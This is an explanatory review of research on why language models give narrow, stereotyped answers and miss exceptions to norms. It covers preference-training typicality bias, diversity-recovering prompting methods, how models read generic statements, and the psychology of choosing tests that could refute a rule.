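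Here x is the request and y is an answer. The reward r(x, y) reflects what raters prefer, and r_true(x, y) is how good the answer really is for the task. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, used to measure how typical it is, and α is the weight raters put on typicality. The noise ε(x) depends only on the request, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same request.

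Training doesn't simply maximise this reward, because the model might then drift into strange text. The usual method looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the base model's, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that distance. Writing π* for the best possible model and ∝ for "is proportional to", the solution is

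π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The next step is to substitute the first equation for r. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π_ref already there gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1, so the tuned model exaggerates the base model's preferences. Suppose two answers are equally good and the base model favours one by 10 to 1. If γ is 3, the tuned model favours it by 10³ to 1, or 1,000 to 1.

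To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. In four other datasets, one of which used GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

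However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more typical and more helpful, so some of the estimated bias could be a justified preference for better answers.

The estimate also has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula for γ, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token (a token is a word or part of one). For two answers of equal length, the average difference is the total difference divided by the number of tokens, so the matching α is 0.57 divided by that number. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. For a 12-token exception, γ would then be about 1.5 if β is 0.1 and about 5.8 if β is 0.01. For a 200-token answer with β at 0.1, it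 would be only 1.03. These figures assume that a bias measured on HelpSteer's answers carries over to answers of any length. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than its size, and a γ of 3 is only an illustration.

### A request for exceptions

Suppose a base model is asked for an exception to the norm that it is wrong to hit people, and it gives one of four valid answers with the invented probabilities in the first column of figures. The last column shows what happens if γ is 3 and all four answers are equally good.

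| Exception | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| You are defending yourself | 50% | 80.4% |
| You are defending someone else | 30% | 17.4% |
| You are both boxers in a match | 15% | 2.2% |
| You are hitting a choking person on the back | 5% | 0.08% |

Someone who asks the base model 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing the choking case at least once. With the tuned model the chance is 1.6%, and most of the 20 answers will be about self-defence. Each of those answers is correct, so scoring them one at a time would show nothing wrong.

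The result depends on raters finding the four answers equally good. If raters who ignored familiarity would prefer the unusual exception by two to one, and β is 0.1, their preference multiplies that exception's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough to cancel the familiar answer's 1,000 to 1 advantage in the earlier example. In theory, a developer could therefore reverse the effect by rewarding surprising exceptions. Stock answers keep their advantage when raters are equally satisfied with any valid exception, as they may well be if they see only one answer at a time.

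Slocum and colleagues identify another possible cause of narrow answers, the KL penalty itself. It can have this effect even if no rater is biased towards familiar text. In their analysis, if a share p of raters prefers an answer, the tuned model's probability for it is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). With β at 0.1, this raises p to the tenth power. If the base model is indifferent between two answers and 80% of raters prefer the first, the tuned model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55% majority for the self-defence answer would give it odds of about 7 to 1.

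The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. If the raters are the problem, developers could adjust the reward to offset the raters' preference for typical answers. Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two parts, so that developers can increase variety without letting the model move further from the base model. They found that this worked better than raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random. At a temperature of 1.4, an ordinary preference-trained model wrote more varied stories about doctors, but some of them broke down into strings of non-words.

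### Where the variety goes

Zhang and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model for poems at each stage of its training and used a program to score how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training.

About 70% of the loss came before preference training began, and the derivation above cannot explain that part. In other models, training on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, according to work by Liu reported in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). After preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test produced answers that all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) also cites evidence that the stage with the largest loss varies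 between model families.

Some habits come from specific training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. The exceptions a model gives most often could similarly come from a few thousand example answers, with little influence from raters.

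The typical case can also reappear after the text has departed from it. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. By default it wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes went on to make the nurse a woman. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

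### Asking for something unlikely

The obvious remedy is to ask for unusual answers. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) tested this by having GPT-4 and ChatGPT fill in blanks in statements of fact. In one template, a person who is allergic to A can't eat B if Z is both a kind of A and an ingredient in B. The models filled in 200 such templates, first without extra instructions and then with the instruction to use "less frequent terms".

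The researchers used another language model to measure how likely the resulting statements were. They subtracted the average log-likelihood of the statements meant to be unusual from that of the ordinary ones, so a positive score means the instruction worked. GPT-4 scored −0.02 and ChatGPT −0.14, so on average the statements meant to be unusual were at least as likely as the ordinary ones. The researchers tried ten wordings of the instruction and got similar results.

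Their method, LINK, scored +0.48. LINK fills in one blank at a time. With butter as the ingredient, for example, it prompts a model for 50 dishes that contain butter, and repeats the prompt to get up to 200. A second model removes false answers. A third ranks the rest by likelihood, and LINK keeps the least likely ones before moving on to the next blank. Human judges found 84% of LINK's statements correct, compared with 78% of GPT-4's and 56% of ChatGPT's, so the unusual content did not make LINK less accurate.

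Most of the benefit came from LINK's procedure. Without the ranking step, LINK's "unusual" statements were indistinguishable from its ordinary ones. Ranking GPT-4's finished statements barely helped, presumably because nearly all of them were ordinary. Replacing an older model with GPT-4 inside LINK also made little difference.

LINK shows that a model can supply unusual material that it doesn't offer when simply asked. But the statements LINK generates are unusual only in their details. A statement about the Tarapacá Region of Chile is less likely than one about the Great Lakes, but both illustrate the same rule rather than an exception to it. A similar procedure for the funeral norm might first list unusual families, then unusual financial arrangements, and then ask which combinations defeat the norm. That would still require a judge who can recognise a good exception, and LINK's fact-checking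 model was not built for moral questions.

Unusual details also made statements harder for GPT-4 to assess. It judged 23.6% of the ordinary statements and 18.7% of the unusual ones correctly, on a test that required the right answer to all 13 versions of each question. People who could use a search engine scored about 83% and 82%. If unusual details make exceptions harder to assess too, a model that filters its own suggestions may throw out some of the best ones.

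### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Part of the problem is that models can often describe a range of answers but not produce it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model played various people and answered each survey question 50 times per person. For 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer every time. The *SimpleStrat* paper, which presents a method for getting varied answers, reports that a model playing rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

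Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model to describe the range of possible answers, for example by requesting five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. In their analysis, a fully narrowed model that is asked for one joke returns the base model's most probable joke. If asked for a list, it returns the most probable list, which contains different jokes but doesn't show how common each is. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it returns the most probable description of the whole range, which can come close to the range that the base model learnt.

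The method raised an automatic diversity score for poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the score for a direct request. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

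Verbalized sampling kept about 67% of the base model's diversity after preference training in the Tulu model, while direct requests kept 24%. Larger models gained more from the method than smaller ones, whose answers sometimes got worse. On questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state, verbalized sampling produced more of the correct answers with almost no errors.

For jokes, though, most of the improvement came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports the same for simple factual questions. GPT-4o found 92.8% of the correct answers when asked for all it could give, up to 100. It found 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original wording of the verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities raised the figure slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. Someone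 looking for exceptions should therefore ask for many at once, but it is unclear whether asking for probabilities also helps.

One version of the prompt may still be useful. It asks for answers from the "tails", each with a probability below a threshold such as 10%. Lowering the threshold made Gemini 2.5 Flash's output more diverse. This is more encouraging than GPT-4's failure to write unlikely statements two years earlier, but the tests measured different things. Five answers can differ greatly even if all of them are fairly common.

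Methods designed for a small set of answers also start to repeat themselves well before someone on a long search has seen enough, as *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* notes. *SimpleStrat* divides up the possible answers and samples from each part, which increased coverage by up to five times on questions with many answers. For a norm, one part might contain exceptions that remove the usual objection, and another might contain exceptions that bring in a competing duty. However, the tests of these methods used questions whose correct answers were all known, whereas the exceptions to a norm are not all known.

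### Fine-tuning on human answers

Further training does not always narrow a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's chance by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

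The researchers tested four small chat models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then trained each model on real people's answers. Small amounts of training sometimes moved a model further from the human level, and one model's ratio on an American survey rose to 2.2 before it fell. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, where they measured how similar two programs were, two of the models started out more varied than people, and training reduced their variety towards the human level.

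This is good evidence that language models need not produce narrow output. It is not evidence against the typicality-bias explanation, because the training used samples of human answers rather than preferences between answers. Skobelev and colleagues point out that adding more preference data does not remove the distortions from preference training.

Matching people's variety would also be a modest achievement for exceptions, since people asked for examples tend to give the same obvious ones. And the ratio is not very sensitive to rare answers. Suppose half of the people asked for an exception mention self-defence, and the other half are split evenly among 50 unusual exceptions, at 1% each. The chance that two answers match is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01², or 0.255. For a model that never gives 25 of the unusual exceptions and gives the other 25 twice as often, the chance is 0.26. Its ratio is 1.02,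 which looks almost perfect, although the model has lost half of the unusual exceptions.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have directly tested whether raters prefer typical text and whether tuned models give less varied answers. They have also tested whether asking for unlikely statements works, but only with older models and factual statements. The claim that the same forces cause models to leave out exceptions to norms is an inference. No one appears to have compared the exceptions a model writes before and after preference training.

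The inference also doesn't explain all of the trouble models have with exceptions. GPT2-XL and BART were better at supporting norms than at undermining them, but neither had preference training, so typicality bias among raters can't have caused that gap. Reporting bias and next-word prediction might have contributed to it.

A direct test would use a model such as Tulu, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. Researchers could ask each version for 100 exceptions to each of the same norms, have people remove the invalid ones, and count how many different exceptions remain. Base models are worse at following instructions, so they would need a few examples in the prompt, and the researchers would have to compare equal numbers of valid answers from each version. If preference training makes unusual exceptions rarer, the number of different exceptions should fall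 after that stage, even if a larger share of the answers is valid. Testing models from several developers would also show whether they miss the same exceptions. If they do, asking a second model would recover fewer of the missing ones.

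## Treating a generalisation as if it had no exceptions

Another proposed explanation is that models struggle to imagine exceptions because they interpret a norm as a universal rule. If a model treats "birds fly" as meaning "all birds fly", nothing would lead it to look for a bird that doesn't.

This explanation fits better when a model applies or reviews a rule and nobody has mentioned exceptions than when someone asks it for an exception. Asking for an exception implies that there is one, so a universal reading should do less damage in that case. The evidence also comes mostly from sentences about animals and objects, so applying it to moral norms requires a further inference.

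### What a generic claims

A single penguin makes the universal claim "all birds fly" false. The statistical claim "most birds fly" depends on the proportion of birds that fly. A generic such as "birds fly" differs from both, because exceptions don't refute it and no fixed proportion makes it true. "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are, as Kirkpatrick and Sterken note in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do. They also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although only female ducks lay eggs.

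Ryu and colleagues fitted a formula to people's ratings of such sentences, which Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable the generic is, from −3 to +3. P, the prevalence, is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C, the cue validity, is how strongly the property suggests that something belongs to the kind, from −3 to +3. If C is 0, raising P from 10 to 90 raises A from about −1.4 to 1.8. If C is 2, A is already 0.7 when P is 10, and it rises only to 2.3 when P is 90. A rare property can support a generic if it is distinctive enough, even though most members of the kind are then exceptions.

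### Twice as many instances as exceptions

Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, built a system that takes a generic such as "birds can fly" and writes instances of it (sparrows can fly) and exceptions to it (penguins can't). It produced 12,562 instances and 6,297 exceptions for 653 generics.

Given "birds can fly", the system looks up kinds of bird in ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, and gets more from GPT-3. It then fills in templates to make sentence openings, such as "Sparrows can" for an instance and "Penguins can't" for an exception. GPT2-XL completes each sentence using constrained decoding, a method that controls which words the output includes or avoids. Here the sentence has to include "fly" or a variant of it. Trained filters then remove sentences that are false, vague, or neither an instance nor an exception.

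The system ended up with fewer exceptions than instances, even though it generated more candidate exceptions (29,962) than candidate instances (22,806). The filters accepted only 21.0% of the candidate exceptions, compared with 55.3% of the candidate instances.

Some of that difference probably comes from the templates. The system can put the same kind of bird into both openings, and most kinds of bird fly. If eight kinds out of ten fly, the "can" opening produces eight true sentences and the "can't" opening produces two, regardless of what GPT-2 has learned about birds. The system does use a language model to rank the openings by how natural they are, which may remove some of the worst ones.

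The count also includes many sentences that are not exceptions in the ordinary sense. For generics about an essential property, Allaway and colleagues counted a relevant alternative property as an exception. They counted "Stars produce light" as an exception to "stars produce radiation", because it counters the idea that stars produce only radiation. But a star that produces light is no exception, especially as light is a form of radiation. Human raters compared the system's top-ranked exceptions with GPT-3's. Of the 1,385 sentences they judged from the system, 1,312 came from the two templates for alternative properties, and only 43 came from the template that produces "Penguins can't fly".

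GPT-3's own results are better evidence of difficulty. It was given three examples of each template and could generate any kind of bird, so it didn't have to write about sparrows that can't fly. Raters accepted 75.8% of its top instances and 51.7% of its top exceptions. The 24-point gap is only a rough measure, because GPT-3 often departed from the requested template and the raters used the same broad definition of an exception. The gap still suggests that exceptions were harder for GPT-3 to write, for reasons beyond the template system.

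A universal reading may stop a model from looking for exceptions, but it can make an exception easier to spot once the model has one to compare with the rule. Allaway and colleagues ran the sentences through a natural language inference model and kept only the exceptions that it labelled as contradicting the generic. The label was wrong, since "penguins can't fly" contradicts "all birds can fly" but not "birds can fly", yet filtering by it raised the share of valid top-ranked exceptions from 63.2% to 83.9%.

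### Accepting "all ducks lay eggs"

In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) defined exceptions more strictly and generated about 370,000 instances and exceptions for about 17,000 generics. They used these to test for overgeneralisation, which here means accepting a false universal claim because the corresponding generic is true.

People also treat generalisations as if they had no exceptions. In earlier experiments, they accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and almost 20% of the time even when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs. Allaway and colleagues found that language models overgeneralised too, and that exceptions reduced the tendency but didn't remove it. The models were also inconsistent about changing their conclusions when given new information.

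However, a reader could accept "all ducks lay eggs" through either of two opposite mistakes. They might strengthen "ducks lay eggs" into a universal claim, which would support the proposed explanation, or weaken "all ducks lay eggs" into a generic, which allows exceptions. Psychologists usually describe the human error in the second way. People who make that error know there are exceptions, so the finding that models overgeneralise doesn't by itself show that they overlook exceptions.

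Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested more directly whether models treat generics as universal claims. After a model agreed that a generic such as "birds fly" was true, the researchers gave it an exception, such as that penguins don't fly, and asked about the generic again. The exception should change the answer only if "birds fly" is taken to mean that all birds fly.

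All seven open models that Leidinger and colleagues tested agreed with a generic less often after being given an exception. On a set of abstract generics such as "Birds have property P", agreement fell to zero for four of the models. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as in line with human reasoning, but they also say that people keep the generic and a classical reasoner rejects it. The abstract sentences are a poor test of this, though, because someone who knows nothing about property P except that eagles lack it has some reason to doubt that birds have it.

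The models also agreed less often after a supporting instance ("owls fly") or an irrelevant fact ("lions have manes"). After irrelevant facts, agreement fell below 50% for four models on everyday generics and below 20% for five models on abstract ones. A universal reading can't explain this, because neither fact contradicts "all birds fly". Perhaps the models treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Only OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral, behaved as a universal reading predicts on the abstract set, where it still agreed with the generic after supporting and irrelevant facts but stopped agreeing after exceptions.

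### One inference with two kinds of rule

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The simplest is defeasible modus ponens, which applies a generalisation to a single case:

Dogs have tails. David is a dog. So David has a tail.

The universal version of the rule is ∀x(dog(x) → tail(x)), meaning that every dog has a tail. The generic version is Gen x(dog(x); tail(x)), where "Gen" means roughly "typically", and it lets us draw a conclusion much as Reiter's default rule does. The two rules lead to the same conclusion about David until we find a tailless dog.

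| Added fact | "Dogs have tails" | "All dogs have tails" |
|---|---|---|
| None | David probably has a tail | David must have a tail |
| Chuck, another dog, has no tail | David probably still has one | The rule is false |
| David has no tail | Withdraw the conclusion and keep the generic | The rule is false |

With no added fact, the 28 models correctly said, on average 80.5% of the time, that one could defeasibly infer from the generic that David has a tail. The researchers also asked whether the conclusion followed deductively. It doesn't follow from the generic, because David might be an exception, but the models answered correctly only 25.1% of the time. It does follow from "all dogs have tails", and they answered correctly 74.8% of the time. They therefore said yes to about 75% of the deductive questions whether or not the rule contained the word "all".

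We would expect this result from models that take generics as universal, but also from models that ignore the word "deductively" or tend to say yes. The models that did best on the defeasible question tended to do worst on the deductive question about the generic, which fits all three explanations.

Chuck is a better test because the correct answer to the defeasible question is still yes. A model that reads the generic as universal should treat Chuck as refuting it and stop drawing conclusions about David. The average score on these questions was 59.2%, about 21 points lower than without Chuck, although most of the newer and larger models did well. When David himself had no tail, which settles the question, the models did much better and correctly declined to infer one 87.0% of the time.

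The best models did well overall. On the 15 least controversial patterns, where guessing would score 50%, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and a 2023 version of GPT-4 93.5%. These scores came from one-word answers. When the researchers told models to write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), scores fell by an average of 11.1 points among the 18 models that had scored above 75%.

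Three models (Yi Chat 34B and two sizes of Llama 2) account for more than half of that fall, and without them the average fall would be under six points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and both versions of GPT-4o improved. So writing out the reasoning did not hurt every strong model, but it exposed some of the mistakes. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked whether Henry the hummingbird drinks nectar, given that hummingbirds do and that another hummingbird, Frank, doesn't. Its output described the inference as being about "all hummingbirds" and acknowledged that Henry was likely to drink nectar, but its final answer was no.

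A model can misread a generalisation and still answer correctly. GPT-4 wrote that the invented generic "Snerfs are happy" implied that all snerfs were happy. Its response then identified a conflict with another rule and gave the answer in the researchers' key.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken identify other errors, such as demanding deductive certainty and rejecting a generic because the property might not be common enough. They suggest that chain-of-thought prompting may encourage too much analysis, or that it reveals gaps in the models' grasp of the concepts.

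### Cats, cheetahs and the Wumox

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tests whether models can judge how new information affects a conclusion. Its dataset has about 95,000 questions based on 8,726 generics about animals. In one example, the premises are that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox (an invented animal) is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then receives more information and has to say whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected.

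The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 12 models. The GPT models answered a smaller set of questions, covering 200 generics.

| Added information | Expected answer | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 99.9 | 95.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 93.6 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
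| Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees | Less likely | 94.2 | 50.9 | 77.5 | 98.6 |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees | No impact | 0.0 | 66.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cats sleep in beds | No impact | 2.1 | 50.0 | 99.8 | 94.3 |

No model did well on every kind of question. Llama 3 had the best overall F1 score, 0.64 out of 1, with each of the three answers weighted equally. Most models were better with strengthening facts than with weakening ones, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were far better with weakening ones.

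GPT-4o's answers are almost exactly what we would expect if it read the generic as a universal rule. If all cats sleep in trees, the Wumox certainly does, and a fact about leopards can't make that more certain. Facts about koalas, dogs and beds are irrelevant. Only the fact about cheetahs matters, because it refutes the rule. But GPT-4o might instead have understood the generic correctly and considered further examples redundant once the rule was given. Allaway and McKeown attribute the low scores on strengthening facts to a bias towards answering "no impact".

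Some of the expected answers are open to question. In a sample of 390 questions, people matched them 79% of the time, or 96% once the researchers set aside questions like those about koalas and cheetahs. People disagreed especially about real exceptions such as "moose that have lost their teeth", which some may have seen as a special case with no bearing on other moose.

### Missing knowledge or a misreading

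A model could fail to find an exception because it doesn't know of one, or because it misunderstands what the generalisation allows. Most of these experiments can't detect missing knowledge, since they give the model the exception. They do show that models make mistakes even when they have all the facts they need.

Invented words help to separate the two problems. Kirkpatrick and Sterken repeated their questions with made-up kinds such as "zarpies", and the pattern of answers hardly changed. In the Wumox experiment, GPT-4 scored 34 points higher on one-step weakening facts when they concerned an invented animal instead of a real one. What GPT-4 had learned about the real animals didn't help it, though odd examples like the toothless moose may partly explain the gap.

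*RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) includes a problem in which Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and she is not in Sweden. By the usual rule for "or", she must be in Stockholm, but anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will reject that conclusion. To check for this kind of knowledge, the researchers first had seven models complete sentences such as "Stockholm is in", and removed any city that at least one model got wrong.

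Each problem had a similar partner in which the conclusion is acceptable, and a model had to get both right. Guessing would score 25%. Only Llama 3 8B scored above 60%. Gemma 2 27B scored 7%, although it was right on every acceptable conclusion. It was also very confident about where the cities were, so knowing a fact was clearly not enough to make a model use it.

However, these problems contain no generics, and some of the questions were about whether the premises "entail" the conclusion. A logician could defend answering yes, so Chan and colleagues may have partly measured how models interpret "entail".

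Knowledge probably matters more when a model has to write the exception. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-2 wrote 1,922 valid exceptions using kinds of things taken from ConceptNet, and another 4,375 using kinds supplied by GPT-3. A longer list of kinds led to more exceptions, even though the same model wrote the sentences.

The evidence that models from 2023 and 2024 misinterpreted generics is stronger than the evidence that they lacked knowledge, at least when the prompt included the exception. But saying that they treated generics as universals doesn't fully describe their behaviour, because they also changed their answers about birds after reading about lions.

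### Models of 2025 and 2026

Abassy and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, two reasoning models from 2026 that write out their steps at length before answering. The models rated how acceptable various generics were, and the researchers compared the ratings with the formula for people.

Like people, the models generally weighed prevalence (how common a property is in a group) against cue validity (how strongly the property indicates membership of that group), though less clearly. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians. A model that read the sentence as "all Canadians are right-handed" would also reject it, but reading generics as universal claims can't explain why models accept generics about rare but distinctive properties.

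Whether a model accepted a generic depended most on whether it judged the generic to be factually true, although models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they considered accurate. When smaller models explained a rejection, they often objected that the statement covered too many members of the kind. In several models, that objection had no separate effect on acceptance once the researchers accounted for judged truth.

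Abassy and colleagues didn't test how the models handle exceptions, but they cite a 2026 study by Peters and colleagues in which models rated generics from science writing as more generalisable than people did. So models can distinguish "birds fly" from "all birds fly" and still apply a generalisation too widely.

*ABD* (2026) tested whether 11 leading models could write exceptions in formal logic. Each problem contained a default rule and several small worlds in which some objects broke it, and the model had to propose a rule that picked out the exceptional objects. When the researchers scored only whether the proposed rule was valid, the stronger models soon reached the maximum score, so they can handle a rule that has exceptions. But the task stated that exceptions existed, much as some updates in *DERELAB* state that an object "is an exception to the rule", so it didn't test whether a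 model would look for one unprompted.

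## Choosing tests that could refute a rule

Someone checking whether a rule has exceptions has to decide which cases to look at. Psychologists have studied this decision since 1960 with a game about numbers, and in 2026 two groups of researchers gave versions of the game to language models. Most of the models preferred cases that fitted their current guess at the rule, and those with the strongest preference tended to do worst. But reviewing a norm differs from playing these games because a case that fits the norm's wording can be the one that refutes it.

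### The 2-4-6 task

In the experiment reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident, and let them continue if they were wrong.

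One 19-year-old student's game went like this:

| Her numbers | Her reason | Conforms? | What she then announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes | |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order | Yes | |
| 20, 22, 24 | The same | Yes | |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the number before | Yes | Add two each time (wrong) |
| 2, 6, 10 | The middle number is the mean | Yes | |
| 1, 50, 99 | The same | Yes | The middle number is the mean (wrong) |
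| 3, 10, 17 | Seven added each time | Yes | |
| 0, 3, 6 | Three added each time | Yes | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
| 12, 8, 4 | The same number subtracted each time | No | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Yes | Any three numbers in order of size (right) |

The rule was any three increasing numbers. Her first four sets all went up by two. Any such set fits the rule, so she would have heard "yes" however many she tried. She needed a set that broke her guess but still fit the rule, such as 1, 4, 9.

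Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced anything. Ten more were right at their second announcement, and 21 eventually succeeded. The six who were right the first time had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong.

Wason also compared each student's reasons with the sets of numbers they wrote at that point and later, and divided the number of sets incompatible with those reasons by the number compatible with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for students who got the rule right first time and 0.24 for those who got it wrong. After students heard that a rule was wrong, their next set still fitted that rule more than half the time.

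A "no" does not necessarily refute the tester's guess. Someone who believes the rule is "add two" expects 6, 4, 2 to fail, so its failure is consistent with that belief. Wason also pointed out that a tester can refute a guess without having a better one in mind. The tester can take a set that conformed to the actual rule, change it so that it no longer fits the guess, and check whether it still conforms to the actual rule.

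### When a fitting case can refute a guess

Wason thought his students relied on confirming evidence. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this description confuses positive testing with confirmation bias. The students mostly tested cases that fit their current hypothesis (positive tests) and seldom tested cases that didn't (negative tests). Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or accepting evidence for a belief more readily than evidence against it. Positive testing is different because it is sometimes the best way to find out that one is wrong.

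Which kind of test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose the tester's guess is "increases by two":

| True rule | The guess is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 conforms |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | Yes: 1, 3, 5 fails | Yes: 4, 6, 2 conforms |
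| Consecutive even numbers, going up | Too broad | Yes: 1, 3, 5 fails | No |
| Increases by two | Correct | No | No |

If the guess and the truth have no cases in common, both kinds of test can refute the guess, but that can't happen here because 2, 4, 6 fits both. Wason deliberately chose a broad rule so that positive tests of the obvious guesses would not refute them. His student still made a guess that only partly overlapped the truth. Her third announcement, that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, covers 12, 8, 4, and that set failed. She already knew the announcement was wrong, but the failure showed her one way it was wrong.

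A tester usually can't know which row applies. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are nevertheless the better bet when the thing to be predicted is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose that the hypothesis covers the same share. The cases it wrongly includes are then as numerous as the cases it wrongly leaves out. But the wrong inclusions are somewhere in a group of size t, and the wrong omissions are somewhere in a group of size 1 − t, so

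chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − t) / t

If a disease affects 1% of people, looking for healthy people in the supposed risk group (a positive test) is 99 times as likely to expose a mistake as looking for patients in the rest of the population.

"Trying to disconfirm" a hypothesis can therefore mean testing cases that the hypothesis rules out, or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. These were the same cases in Wason's game, but they usually differ for norms.

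### Norms with overlooked exceptions

The norm that you should return what you borrow is worded to cover every loan, but it is right for slightly fewer, so anyone who treats it as a strict rule has a hypothesis that is too broad. Plato's case of a weapon borrowed from a friend who has since gone mad is a positive test, because the weapon is on loan and the norm requires returning it.

A negative test would involve something that nobody lent you. For example, you should return a wallet you find in the street to its owner, which shows that the norm doesn't cover every duty to hand things over. But the wallet isn't an exception to the norm, because the norm covers only borrowed things. Someone who runs only negative tests may discover that another rule is needed as well, but won't find any exceptions to the original one.

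Routine positive tests are not much better. If 2% of loans are exceptions, ten loans picked at random will include at least one exception 18% of the time, and ten loans of library books may include none. If the tester can identify a class of odd loans with 20% exceptions, ten of those will include at least one 89% of the time. All of these are positive tests, and the difference comes from how unusual the cases are.

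The labels "positive" and "negative" switch if the tester's hypothesis is about the exceptions. Someone might believe that the only loans you needn't return are weapons and stolen goods. That list is too narrow, just as "add two" was, and examining more weapons won't reveal the missing exceptions. The tester has to examine loans that aren't on the list, which are negative tests of the list but positive tests of the norm.

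Klayman and Ha's argument may explain why this is slow. Suppose again that 2% of loans are exceptions and that the list also covers 2% of loans, but only half of the listed loans are real exceptions. Checking a listed loan exposes a mistake half the time, while checking an unlisted one does so about 1% of the time. A tester who checked only where mistakes were easiest to find would remove the false exceptions from the list but would not find the missing ones.

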